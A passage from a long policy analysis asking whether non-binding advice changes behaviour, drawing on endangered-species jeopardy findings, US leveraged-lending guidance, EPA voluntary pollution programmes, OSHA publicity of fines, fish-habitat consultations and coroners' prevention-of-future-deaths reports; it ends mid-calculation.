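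The legal duty to avoid jeopardy was in force throughout the years in the table, so it cannot by itself explain why findings became rarer. The timing of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1997 Klamath ruling suggests that it may have contributed. The ruling let the irrigation districts' lawsuit go ahead, which gave the wildlife agencies a new reason to expect legal challenges. But it applied equally to NOAA Fisheries, and Evans and colleagues found no trend in that agency's jeopardy rate between 2000 and 2017.

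The courts also put little pressure on the agencies to find less harm. The wildlife agencies assess damage to critical habitat in the same opinions, and Owen found only 26 rulings in 38 years on the Act's ban on such damage. Until late 2010, every plaintiff was an environmental group. Plaintiffs won 19 of the 26 cases, so an agency that worried only about losing in court would have had reason to make more adverse findings.

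If the Fish and Wildlife Service was avoiding adverse findings, the pressure to do so probably came from elsewhere. Li suspects budget cuts, a growing workload, political pressure to limit economic effects, and internal pressure. Clark raised similar possibilities and said that nobody knew the answer. Their employer, Defenders of Wildlife, campaigns for stronger protection of wildlife and complained that the Service had "virtually ceased" to find that projects threaten a species. None of them offered direct evidence, such as a case in which superiors had reversed a biologist's finding.

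The best comparison of the two agencies' work concerns sea turtles, which both protect. Evansen, Li and Malcom (2020), in *Same law, diverging practice*, scored more than 120 consultations on Army Corps projects in Florida against the handbook both agencies are supposed to follow. Consultations from NOAA Fisheries were 1.4 times as likely to receive a higher score for completeness. The Fish and Wildlife Service's South Florida office had approved some projects by putting a sticker on the Corps's request, with no written analysis.

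The scorers knew which agency had written each document, and a complete document can still reach the wrong conclusion. The study is also stronger evidence that biologists were overworked than that they were afraid to report jeopardy. The Fish and Wildlife Service handled far more consultations than NOAA Fisheries on similar funding, and finished 80% of its formal ones within the standard 135 days, compared with 30% at NOAA Fisheries. A biologist may report no jeopardy because they had no time to notice a danger or because they decided not to mention it. More staff would help in the first case, but biologists would need protection from political pressure in the second.

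Evans and colleagues suggest that a lighter caseload may also make NOAA Fisheries more confident about finding jeopardy and defending the decision. But in Owen's figures for fish, the Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy more often than NOAA Fisheries, even when the Utah office is excluded. The ranking of the two agencies depends on the species and years in the sample, so it is weak evidence that either is timid.

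Evidence from changes of government is also inconclusive. Owen found no jeopardy opinions about fish at either agency between President Obama's inauguration in January 2009 and the end of that year. The new administration may have discouraged such opinions, or it may have encouraged other agencies to propose less harmful projects. The result may also be due to chance, since the difference from the Bush years was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

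### Projects too small to threaten a species

Most projects could not wipe out a species even if they went ahead unchanged. The Fish and Wildlife Service settled 92.3% of its 2008–15 consultations informally. Informal consultations end without a biological opinion (Senatore 2013, *A Comment on "Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms"*). Many projects that do receive an opinion are meant to help wildlife. Owen read 138 opinions closely and found that the biologists expected a net benefit to habitat in 45% of them and net harm in 32%.

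As this explanation predicts, jeopardy findings are most common for species with few animals left and for projects that cover a wide area. NOAA Fisheries found jeopardy in 5.7% of its judgements about North Atlantic right whales and 1.2% of those about green sea turtles. Decisions about fisheries and pesticides, which can affect several species across a whole region, led to jeopardy findings more often than decisions about other kinds of work. NOAA Fisheries also divides many of its species, including Pacific salmon, into separately protected populations, and a project can endanger one of these more easily than an entire species.

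This explains why the rate is low but not why it fell so far. The typical project may have become less harmful since 1991, but the counts don't include the size of each project, so they cannot show whether it did.

Whether a project seems too small to matter also depends on what the biologists compare it with. In a case that reached a federal appeals court in 2010, a development would destroy 234.5 acres of critical habitat for two protected animals and 242.2 acres for a protected plant. The Fish and Wildlife Service found neither jeopardy nor unlawful damage to the habitat, because the project would destroy less than 1% of each species' critical habitat, and the court agreed. Fifty such projects on different land could destroy nearly half the habitat without any one of them seeming important. Evansen and colleagues found that both agencies commonly neglected the effects of projects they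 had already approved.

Owen argues that the Act's wording doesn't allow this exception, since it forbids the "destruction or adverse modification" of critical habitat without specifying a size. Yet in 4,048 opinions, neither agency found unlawful damage to habitat without also finding jeopardy. The wildlife agencies therefore influenced how many projects counted as harmless. They may have defined the ban narrowly to avoid conflict, or because they couldn't enforce it against every culvert and gravel pit.

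### The dispute over economic effects

Clark used Malcom and Li's count to argue that critics' claims of economic damage from the Act have no basis in fact. Glen, Wahlberg and colleagues (2016) replied in a letter titled *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations reveals nothing regarding their economic impacts*. They saw no reason to doubt the main empirical findings but disputed the conclusion about cost.

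Nossaman, a law firm whose attorneys helped write the letter and whose clients include companies and public agencies that go through consultation, explained the reasoning. Malcom and Li had measured the burden by the number of jeopardy findings and the length of consultations, reporting a median of 13 days for informal consultations and 62 for formal ones. But a consultation's length may not reflect the number or cost of the changes it requires. The Fish and Wildlife Service also decides when formal consultation begins, so the reported length may leave out months of earlier negotiation. The Service doesn't collect figures on compliance costs.

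The lawyers are right about this. If each of the 6,829 formal consultations had led to changes costing $50,000, for example, the total would have been about $340 million, and the number of jeopardy findings would still have been two. The count is especially poor evidence of low costs if agencies avoid jeopardy findings by changing their projects early, because they then pay for changes without receiving a finding. If the Service is reluctant to find jeopardy, the low count may mean low costs, but also weak protection for wildlife. Clark's essay raised that possibility too, so the same number supported both a defence of the Act and a complaint about how the Service applied it.

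In 2017 Li made a more cautious claim, telling Congress there was no compelling evidence that the gains for wildlife had come at the expense of jobs or the economy nationally. That is compatible with the lawyers' point that nobody has measured the costs. In July 2025 Defenders of Wildlife (2025) still cited the original count of 88,290 consultations to rebut a newspaper editorial that had called environmental review a failure.

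### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Draft opinions would be the most useful evidence. Researchers could compare those that found jeopardy with the final versions. If the project changed, the acting agency probably gave way. If the conclusion changed but the project and the biology did not, somebody at the wildlife agency probably backed down.

Draft opinions would not show dangers that the agencies dealt with, or ignored, before anyone started writing. To find these, researchers would need each version of a project's description from the informal talks. They could also give the original project files to outside biologists, without revealing the official conclusion, and ask whether the project threatened the species. If these biologists also rarely found jeopardy, most projects were probably harmless from the start.

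Owen's interviews show that biologists will talk if they can remain anonymous. But Owen asked about critical habitat, not pressure from superiors, and interviewed only wildlife agency staff. Engineers and planners at the acting agencies could say what they had altered, what it cost, and whether they still feared a jeopardy opinion. Such interviews would fit well with Nossaman's proposal to compare cases in depth.

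On present evidence, jeopardy findings have always been uncommon most likely because most projects are small, and partly because acting agencies change their projects early. Neither reason explains very well why the Fish and Wildlife Service almost stopped making these findings after 2008. Reluctance or overwork probably contributed, but nobody has shown how much.

### More obedience and fewer findings

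Suppose that 20 projects would each endanger a species. A regulator without legal backing might object to all 20 and persuade eight operators to change their plans. A regulator with legal backing might object to only five, and all five operators might obey. Its success rate would be 100% instead of 40%, but it would have changed fewer dangerous projects. If fear of a finding had also led ten of the other operators to change their plans in advance, legal backing would have changed 15 projects in total, compared with eight without it.

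Operators change their plans early because they expect an adverse finding if they don't, so a regulator that almost never makes one gradually loses this influence as well. The National Transportation Safety Board, whose recommendations are not binding, doesn't face the same trade-off.

The wildlife agencies seem to have taken a middle course. None of the 138 opinions that Owen read closely found jeopardy, but 96% of them imposed conditions to reduce the harm to protected fish. Typical conditions were replanting shade along a stream or working only when few fish were present. Acting agencies have less reason to fight such minor changes than a jeopardy opinion. Owen thought most of the conditions would bring real benefits, but that overall they would only slow the loss of habitat. Legal backing may thus lead a regulator to replace a few severe findings with many mild ones, which a count of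 jeopardy opinions leaves out.

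## Whether the threat of later compulsion is needed: bank guidance and voluntary environmental programmes

The conditions that wildlife agencies attach to a project are backed by statute from the start. Operators can refuse other advice, but refusal may lead to a law or an order later. Sceptics of voluntary measures argue that advice achieves little without this threat. The best evidence on this comes from guidance to American banks on risky loans and from programmes in which companies volunteered to cut pollution.

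### A firm's choice when a law may follow

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluting firm an agreement to cut its emissions. If the firm refuses, the legislature may impose a cut. Let *q* be the chance that it does, $C_V$ the cost of the agreement and $C_L$ the cost of complying with the law. The firm accepts when

$$C_V \le q\,C_L$$

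Segerson and Miceli noted in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) that an agreement can cost a firm less than a law demanding the same cut in pollution, because the firm has more freedom to choose its methods. The inequality isolates the effect of the background threat by leaving out the firm's own gain from avoiding the harm, its reputation and any legal risk it already faces.

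In an example with invented numbers, a law would make a factory cut its emissions at a cost of $10 million, while a voluntary agreement would achieve the same cut for $6 million. If the chance of legislation is 70%, refusing the agreement costs the factory $7 million on average, so it signs. If an election halves that chance to 35%, refusing costs only $3.5 million on average, and the factory declines.

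The regulator could still negotiate a smaller cut. The factory would now accept any agreement costing up to $3.5 million, which pays for a cut of 58 tonnes. A regulator that cares only about tonnes expects a cut of 35 if it waits for the law, so both sides prefer any agreement between 35 and 58 tonnes to no agreement. When the chance of legislation was 70%, the range was 70 to 117 tonnes. A weaker threat may therefore produce a weaker agreement rather than none, so we can learn little about whether the threat matters by counting the agreements firms sign. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the size of the cut also depends on which side has more bargaining power, and the regulator can offer a subsidy instead of a threat, as the Californian whale programme does when it pays ships to slow down.

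In an industry with many firms, each can hope that its rivals will cut emissions enough to satisfy the legislature. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled firms that face an emissions tax if the industry as a whole misses a target. They found that some firms still have reason to join, even though the others benefit without contributing. An industry can therefore meet a voluntary target while many of its members ignore the advice.

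### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

A leveraged loan goes to a company with large debts relative to its earnings, often to pay for a takeover. Three agencies supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In March 2013 they jointly published the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013) in the Federal Register. They asked banks to set limits on their leveraged lending, test how the loans would perform in a downturn, have people outside the lending team value the borrowers' businesses, and give managers reports on the loans at least quarterly.

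Lenders commonly call a loan leveraged if it takes the borrower's total debt above four times its annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. The agencies wrote in the guidance that debt above six times earnings "raises concerns for most industries", and that supervisors usually consider a borrower able to cope if it can repay at least half its debt within five to seven years. For a company that earns $100 million a year, debt above $600 million would raise concerns, and repaying half of $600 million in seven years would take about $43 million a year.

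The agencies described the document as "not a rulemaking action", but they set a compliance date two months after publication and called its contents minimum expectations. They warned that a bank with poor controls might be found to be engaging in unsafe and unsound practices, which can lead to binding orders and fines. They also warned that examiners would probably rate a loan "substandard" if the borrower had no realistic prospect of reducing its debts.

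These warnings were hard to ignore because examiners have continuing power over banks. They return to the same bank year after year, and at the largest banks they are present almost permanently. They can tell a bank to correct a problem, and a bank with poor supervisory ratings may struggle to win approval for a merger. A bank that disregarded the guidance to make one profitable loan therefore risked much more than the profit on that loan. On the yardstick for the operator's choice, this risk is mainly existing legal exposure (*pL*) and only partly the prospect of a new rule (*qM*). The guidance is therefore better evidence about advice from a body that already has power over its recipients than about advice backed by a possible future law.

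The agencies' paperwork estimates imply that each of 75 institutions would spend about 1,150 hours setting up the necessary systems and a little over 1,000 hours a year running them. A large bank could easily afford that. It would lose more in fees and interest on the loans it had to turn down. The draft had drawn only 16 comment letters, most of them broadly supportive, so few banks seem to have expected much disruption.

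### Which banks cut back, and who replaced them

Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, studied how the guidance affected lending. Using records of syndicated loans, which several lenders share, they compared the largest and most closely supervised banks with other banks and with lenders outside bank supervision. They looked separately at the periods after the guidance and after November 2014, when the agencies published answers to frequently asked questions about it.

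The guidance affected mainly the large, closely supervised banks, and only after the clarification. The share of speculative-grade term loans from regulated banks also fell notably only then. If the agencies' expertise had been enough, banks should have started cutting back in 2013, when they first read the advice, and smaller banks should have responded too. The difference between large and small banks fits the legal view well, though large banks also made most of these loans and so had more to cut.

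The delay has two plausible explanations. Banks may not have understood what the agencies wanted until the agencies answered their questions, just as English hospitals interpreted the same recommendation in different ways. Or banks may have understood in 2013 but doubted that anyone would enforce the guidance. The agencies published their answers on the same day as a critical review of banks' leveraged lending, which showed banks how serious supervisors were. The timing therefore can't show which explanation is right.

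Lenders outside bank supervision could read the same published warnings about excessive debt, yet they increased their lending and took over some of the business that banks gave up. This suggests that the warnings alone persuaded few lenders. But comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect of supervision, because they competed for the same borrowers. Suppose banks cut their loans from 100 to 80 while other lenders go from 50 to 65 by picking up 15 of the lost 20. The gap between the two groups narrows by 35 loans, although the guidance has reduced bank lending by only 20 loans and total lending by only five.

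Kim and colleagues did not find that the other lenders had laxer standards than banks, but they found that these lenders borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their additional loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks indirectly. The largest banks changed their conduct, but the danger to the financial system probably fell by less than those banks' own figures implied.

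The link between banks and these lenders has since become a larger concern. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report which found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade. The private credit industry, whose funds lend investors' money directly to companies, had reached $1.8 trillion by spring 2026. Federal Reserve examiners were then asking major banks how much they had lent to such funds, according to The Business Times' *US Fed seeks details on US banks' exposure to private credit firms*. One of the largest funds, run by Blackstone, owed about 70 cents for every dollar of its investors' money.

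### From guidance to rescission

The guidance began to lose force well before the agencies withdrew it. In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO whether it counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The agencies argued that the guidance was not binding, and that they could act against a bank only after finding separately that it had behaved unsafely. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), GAO agreed that the guidance set no binding norm, but concluded that the Act also covers statements of policy, so the agencies should have submitted the guidance to Congress.

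Two weeks later Congressman Blaine Luetkemeyer told the agencies that the guidance was therefore not in effect, and that examiners should stop using it to formally demand that banks correct problems. This account comes from LSTA (2017), the trade association whose members arrange and trade these loans. His complaint shows that critics thought the guidance got its force from examiners writing it into their findings. They objected to that practice, but could have tolerated the guidance as advice.

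In September 2018 the banking agencies stated jointly that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not take enforcement action over departures from it. They made this a formal rule in 2021. By May 2019, according to the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report, loans to companies with debts above six times earnings made up a larger share of new large corporate loans than at the earlier peaks of 2007 and 2014. We would expect this if banks had followed the guidance because of the threat of enforcement. But investors were also eager to buy such loans, and the figures include loans from lenders that the guidance never covered, so they are only modest evidence that the weaker threat caused the rise.

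The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance on 5 December 2025. They called it overly restrictive and said it had contributed to a fall in banks' share of the market, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). They replaced it with eight general considerations and, according to American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance*, left open the possibility of a revised version. The Federal Reserve had taken no action at that point (White & Case, *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*).

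The agencies' argument about market share explains little of the change in banks' share of the largest deals. Collection Industry News' *Private credit’s cracks open door for Wall Street banks’ comeback* gives figures from the data firm PitchBook for company buyouts with financing above $1 billion. Banks provided about 80% of this financing in the five years before 2023, 39% in 2023 and just over 50% in 2025. The fall came a decade after the guidance, following steep rises in interest rates and a banking crisis, and banks had recovered some of their share before the agencies withdrew the guidance. Smaller loans may have moved to other lenders earlier.

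Regulators also kept their underlying power when they withdrew the guidance. Examiners will still review banks' lending standards, the ratings they give their loans and the money they set aside for losses, according to the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025). If banks go back to lending to very heavily indebted borrowers, that will suggest the specific advice had mattered. If they don't, the prospect of examination may have been enough, though banks might also stay cautious because so many of these borrowers are already struggling.

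### When guidance binds in practice

Interviews help to explain why a bank might obey guidance that its supervisor calls optional. Parrillo (2018) told Congress that his study of agency guidance covered policy statements, the category in which GAO had placed the leveraged lending guidance. Banks need their supervisors' approval for important transactions, deal continually with the same officials, and employ large compliance departments, all of which he associates with strong pressure to comply.

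Parrillo did not conclude that officials usually set out to coerce firms. Officials often have ordinary reasons for refusing to let a firm depart from guidance. Considering each request takes staff time, and a company that has paid to follow the guidance will complain if a rival receives an exception. Firms can therefore face a credible threat even when no official has made or intended one.

American courts have had to decide when such pressure turns advice into a regulation. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), electricity companies and industry associations challenged Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on how closely plants should monitor their air pollution. The document said it was only guidance, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., looked at how EPA used it. The court held that guidance is binding in practice if an agency treats it like a regulation, bases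 enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. It set the document aside because EPA had skipped the public comment procedure that a regulation requires.

The same court was more lenient in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), which concerned EPA guidance on permits for coal mines. It accepted that applicants might feel pressure to conform, but concluded that the guidance was not a regulation because applicants and states could legally ignore it. The two decisions are hard to apply when nobody states the consequences of refusal, as is also the case with the US government's 2026 requests to AI developers. GAO considered mainly the text of the leveraged lending guidance and what the agencies said about it. Under the 2000 test, a court would also have wanted to know what examiners told banks, much of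 which is confidential.

The law thus gives agencies a reason to keep their threats vague. If EPA openly tells a company to comply or lose its permit, a court may strike down the guidance. But if an agency says too little, companies may not realise that refusing has consequences, which is one explanation for the banks' slow response in 2013.

### Companies that volunteered to cut toxic emissions

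EPA and industry associations have also run voluntary programmes for companies. Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, counted 42 such federal initiatives after 1988, with more than 7,000 participants by 1998. The best studied is 33/50, which began in 1991. EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and total releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

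The total overstates the programme's success. The comparison began in 1988, so it includes cuts that companies made before EPA invited them to join. It also includes cuts by companies that never joined. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, so the law already required companies to phase them out.

Comparing participants with other companies does not solve the problem, because companies chose whether to join. A company that has just ordered cleaner equipment for its own reasons has a strong incentive to join for the public recognition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants cut their emissions by 40% and other companies by 25%. The programme appears to account for 15 percentage points of the participants' cut. If their emissions would have fallen by 35% anyway, it accounts for only five.

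Early research tried to allow for this and still found an effect. Khanna and Damon reported in 1999 that participation had significantly reduced chemical companies' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It had also lowered their current return on investment, which suggests that the cuts were costly. Later studies with better controls were less favourable. In 2006 Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that the programme had not reduced participants' emissions in several industries. In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, who is not the Khanna of the 1999 study, attributed the decline mainly to a trend independent of the programme.

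It is unclear how much of a threat these companies faced. Innes and Sam (2008) quote EPA's promise that a company would "receive no special scrutiny" if it declined to join, but they found that participants received fewer inspections afterwards, so refusing may have carried a penalty. Congress had also told EPA in 1990 to regulate emissions of many toxic chemicals, and Khanna and Damon thought that companies joined partly to avoid high costs under such rules. If the later estimates are right, a moderate threat and the promise of good publicity led about 1,300 companies to join the programme but did not change their emissions much.

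EPA made the rewards explicit in a later programme, Performance Track. Participants could report less often, hold more flexible air permits and receive faster reviews of their water discharge permits. These benefits reduce the net cost of following the advice, as Segerson and Miceli's subsidy does, but they make it harder to attribute a company's conduct to the advice.

### Advice without a threat, and threats without much effect

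Some advice works without a threat of later compulsion. In 1991 EPA began Green Lights, which encouraged companies to install efficient lighting wherever the savings gave them a good return. EPA had no power to make an office change its lights. Companies upgraded them because the programme drew managers' attention to savings they had overlooked, so the advice worked by raising *B*, the operator's own gain. Participants chose to join, as they did in 33/50, and some would have found the savings without help, but no plausible background threat explains their conduct.

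The Boston-area transit authority that put cameras in its streetcars after a derailment is a similar case, though a public body that has just had an accident can reasonably expect stricter rules if it does nothing. Many of the National Transportation Safety Board recommendations that companies accept also carry more of a threat than they seem to, because manufacturers know that the aviation regulator can order airlines to carry out a repair. Advice without any possibility of later compulsion is rare, and the clearest successes involve changes that cost the operator little or save it money.

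A credible threat does not guarantee results either. The chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people and made stricter regulation a real possibility. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but at first nobody outside the company checked whether they followed them, and the association did not punish failures. King and Lenox found in a 2000 study that members had been reducing their emissions more slowly than other chemical companies.

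Banks could also comply only on paper. Lenders often let a borrower count the savings it expects from a merger as if it had already made them. A company with debts of $650 million and earnings of $100 million has debts of 6.5 times earnings, above the level that worried the agencies. If it adds $20 million of expected savings to its earnings, the ratio falls to 5.4, even though the loan is the same. The agencies had foreseen this and told banks to check for overly optimistic projections, but an examiner can compare a ratio with a threshold much faster than they can judge whether a merger will save $20 million.

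Segerson and Miceli assume in their inequality that the regulator can tell whether the firm has kept its side of the agreement. A legislature deciding whether to regulate chemical companies can quickly count the members of Responsible Care, but it needs years of data to measure their emissions. If membership alone makes a law less likely, a company can escape most of the threat of regulation by joining and doing little else.

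## Whether publicity and a duty to reply can take the place of compulsion

Chemical companies could join Responsible Care and do little else because, at first, nobody outside a company checked what it did. Publicity might make this harder by showing customers, workers and investors how a company behaves. A duty to reply might make advice harder to ignore, since the recipient must either act or explain in writing why it won't. Both tools are much cheaper than passing and enforcing a law, so they would be attractive substitutes if they changed conduct as much.

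### Press releases about workplace safety fines

The strongest evidence on publicity comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which fines employers for breaking workplace safety rules and announces some of the fines in press releases to local newspapers and the trade press. Before 2009 its ten regional offices largely set their own criteria for these releases. In May 2009 headquarters told them to issue one whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the regions.

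*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold to isolate the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about the first. OSHA told only its own staff about the threshold, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it.

Johnson then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres (about three miles). The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Near employers just above the threshold, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than near employers just below it. If the releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release was

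$$\frac{0.40}{0.24} \approx 1.7\ \text{fewer violations per inspection}$$

Inspectors usually found about 2.3, so this is a fall of 73%. Johnson found a smaller effect among workplaces up to 50 kilometres away.

Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. That number is uncertain, because the margin of error around the 1.7 behind it runs from about 0.4 to 2.9. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a more conservative equivalent of 40 or more inspections, which would still be a large effect for one press release.

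But publicity worked only in some places. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release reduced violations at workplaces within ten kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection. Where unions were scarce, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. Johnson also found no improvement in states with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by barring contracts that require workers to pay union fees. Johnson concludes that employers feared what their workers might do with the information, such as demand safer conditions or higher pay. On this account, a damaging news story changes an employer's conduct only if someone who reads it can penalise the employer.

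These releases announced fines under binding law, so the study measures what publicity adds to a mandate, not how employers would have reacted to a release about advice they were free to ignore. A manager who reads about a neighbour's fine may worry about bad press (a rise in *R*) or about an inspection (a rise in *p*). The result for unions does not fully separate the two, because workers can complain to OSHA and a complaint can trigger an inspection. Neighbouring employers also reduced violations of rules unrelated to the publicised case by as much as they reduced violations of the rules involved. They were therefore doing more than learning which rules OSHA was prioritising, but a general fear of inspectors would produce the same pattern as a fear of bad press.

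A regulator can also stop publicising its findings without changing any law. *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, February 2025) reports that OSHA issued no press releases for weeks after 16 January 2025. OSHA's *News Releases* page shows it was announcing penalties again by early 2026.

### Ratings with no penalty attached

Environmental ratings come closer to a test of publicity alone. In a study published in 2010, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel examined several hundred companies rated for ethical investors by a private agency that had no power to fine anyone. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies. Johnson cites the study as evidence that disclosure improves performance.

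The ratings had an effect without a penalty, which counts against the claim that operators respond only to compulsion. But the improvement came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries, which had reason to fear regulators as well as investors, and from companies with cheap ways to improve, for which *C* was low. The ratings therefore seem to have worked best where the operator was already close to acting.

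### Fish habitat: advice that an agency must answer

NOAA Fisheries, which writes jeopardy opinions about whales, also advises other agencies on the waters and seabed that commercially fished species need to spawn, feed and grow. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law, calls these areas essential fish habitat. The Act gives NOAA Fisheries no power to protect these areas from other agencies' projects, but it requires those agencies to consider the advice and reply to it.

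According to NOAA Fisheries' *EFH Consultations*, a federal agency that plans, funds or permits a project that may damage essential fish habitat notifies NOAA Fisheries and consults it. NOAA Fisheries must then recommend ways to protect the habitat, and the agency has 30 days to reply in writing. The reply must describe how the agency will avoid, reduce or offset the damage. If the agency rejects a recommendation, it must explain why, and the regulations require a scientific justification for any disagreement about the project's effects.

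An agency that intends to reject NOAA Fisheries' advice must normally reply at least ten days before it approves the project. NOAA Fisheries can use that time to take the disagreement to more senior officials. The schedule for one project on the Permitting Dashboard, a federal website that tracks large infrastructure projects, gives NOAA Fisheries ten days after it receives the agency's unsigned decision to close the consultation or refer the remaining issues to headquarters. Permitting agencies still don't have to comply, as the New England Fishery Management Council, which helps manage the region's fisheries, confirms.

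There seem to be no national figures on how many of these recommendations agencies accept or even answer, but the system would allow an unusually clean test of a duty to reply. NOAA Fisheries must also send recommendations to state agencies whose projects would harm the habitat, but according to its *Non-Federal Actions*, state agencies have no duty to answer. Researchers could compare how often federal and state agencies adopted the same advice on similar projects, such as dredging a harbour. Federal and state agencies differ in other ways, but the adviser, the subject and the lack of any power to compel would be the same.

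The duty to reply may also carry some legal risk. A federal agency's written reasons become part of the record of its decision, and a court can set aside a decision that the agency has not reasonably explained. This is a weaker version of the pressure on the Bureau of Reclamation at Klamath. If federal agencies turn out to follow habitat advice more often than states do, the threat of a lawsuit might explain part of the difference.

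### Coroners' reports on preventing future deaths

In England and Wales, recipients of coroners' reports about preventable deaths have a duty to reply, but there is almost no way to enforce it. Coroners investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. Since 2013, they have had to report a concern to whoever may be able to act if the evidence in a case suggests that other people will die unless somebody does (*Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* traces the history of the duty to report). Recipients include hospitals, prisons, government departments and private companies.

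The recipient has 56 days to reply unless the coroner grants an extension. The reply must say what the recipient has done or will do, and when, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. The coroner forwards the report and the reply to the Chief Coroner, who publishes most of them online.

Coroners can only raise a concern. Chief Coroner (2025), the annual report for 2024, says that journalists often wrongly describe coroners' reports as recommendations, when coroners have no authority to recommend a particular remedy. A hospital is therefore free to choose a solution that suits its patients, but compliance is harder to judge because there is no specified action to compare with what the hospital did.

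The coroner's job ends once they have sent the report. They cannot punish anyone for failing to reply, and under official guidance even chasing a reply would exceed their powers, according to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026). The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, thinks this is right because coroners are "judges, not regulators".

### How many recipients reply

Official figures suggest that nearly all recipients of coroners' reports eventually reply. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, and by September 2025 only 16, about 2%, still lacked a reply from at least one recipient. According to Weightmans' *Coroners Are Judges, Not Regulators* (2026), the most recent annual report, published in September 2026, lists 647 reports for 2025, of which 23, or just under 4%, had a reply outstanding.

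Researchers who looked for the replies themselves found many fewer. In *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of reports about blood-thinning drugs, National Health Service (NHS) bodies had answered 51% of the reports they received, and only 38% on time. Government bodies had answered 29% and professional bodies 19%. In *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, fewer than half of the recipients had a published reply. According to Hill Dickinson's *The limits of PFD Reports*, 62% of reports about maternal deaths had received no response.

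Part of the gap comes from how replies were counted. The Chief Coroner's figures come from coroners' offices and include very late replies, while the researchers could count only replies published online. But unpublished replies would have to be extremely common to turn 98% into less than half. The studies also cover mostly older reports, and recipients may have become more likely to reply since the Chief Coroner began naming those that did not.

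The first list of names appeared on 31 December 2024. It covered 46 organisations, including universities, police forces and NHS trusts, according to Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025), which knew of at least one that had in fact replied. The Chief Coroner has published a new list every six months since. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) shows how many reports remain on each:

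| Reply due | Reports still listed as lacking a reply |
|---|---|
| January to mid-December 2024 | 25 |
| Mid-December 2024 to mid-June 2025 | 12 |
| Mid-June to mid-December 2025 | 9 |
| Mid-December 2025 to mid-June 2026 | 3 |

The first row covers almost a year, so the number per half-year barely changed at first and then fell sharply. Timing probably doesn't explain the fall, because the Chief Coroner removes a report once the reply arrives, and older reports have had longer to drop off, which would lower the earlier numbers. Record-keeping still could. The page lists 25 reports from 2024, although the Chief Coroner had counted only 16 outstanding in September 2025, and the lists depend on coroners' offices reporting which replies are missing. Even so, public naming does seem to have produced replies.

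### What the replies promise, and whether anyone checks

A reply is worth little if it lacks substance. In a 2023 study summarised in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, Baker and colleagues read 210 replies to reports on deaths associated with mental health between 2010 and 2020. Three themes recurred: organisations sent generic answers that did not address the coroner's concerns, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or shifted the blame to another organisation.

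These themes come from a close reading, not a count, so they don't show what proportion of replies were evasive. Some replies no doubt described real changes, but coroners have no power to test a recipient's claim to have changed its practice, as the law firm TLT points out, and no other body monitors whether recipients keep their promises. The public database doesn't show whether a hospital that promised new training went on to provide it.

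Clyde & Co note that 2% of replies are missing and infer that the system is broadly effective and may not need substantial reform. That inference holds if the aim is to obtain replies, but the reply rate cannot show whether fewer people died or whether any hospital acted differently as a result.

### Whether giving reasons changes the decision

There is a reasonable case for a duty to reply. Someone has to read the finding, which matters in an overloaded hospital. A manager who tries to write a refusal may find no good reason for one. After a second death, a family's lawyer could also produce the reply in which the hospital dismissed the danger, so a poor refusal raises *p*, the chance of a legal loss.

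The objection is that a recipient can send a vague reply instead of acting or honestly refusing. Suppose the burden on a hospital is 50 for fixing a problem, 20 for appearing on a public list of non-responders, and 2 for writing a vague letter. The hospital would do nothing without the duty to reply. Adding the duty and the list would only lead it to write the letter, which is the smallest of the three burdens. Publicising the list more widely would not help, since the letter already keeps the hospital off it.

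Now suppose that an inspector reviews 40% of replies a year later, and that an exposed empty promise costs the hospital 150. The expected cost of the vague letter is

$$2 + 0.4 \times 150 = 62$$

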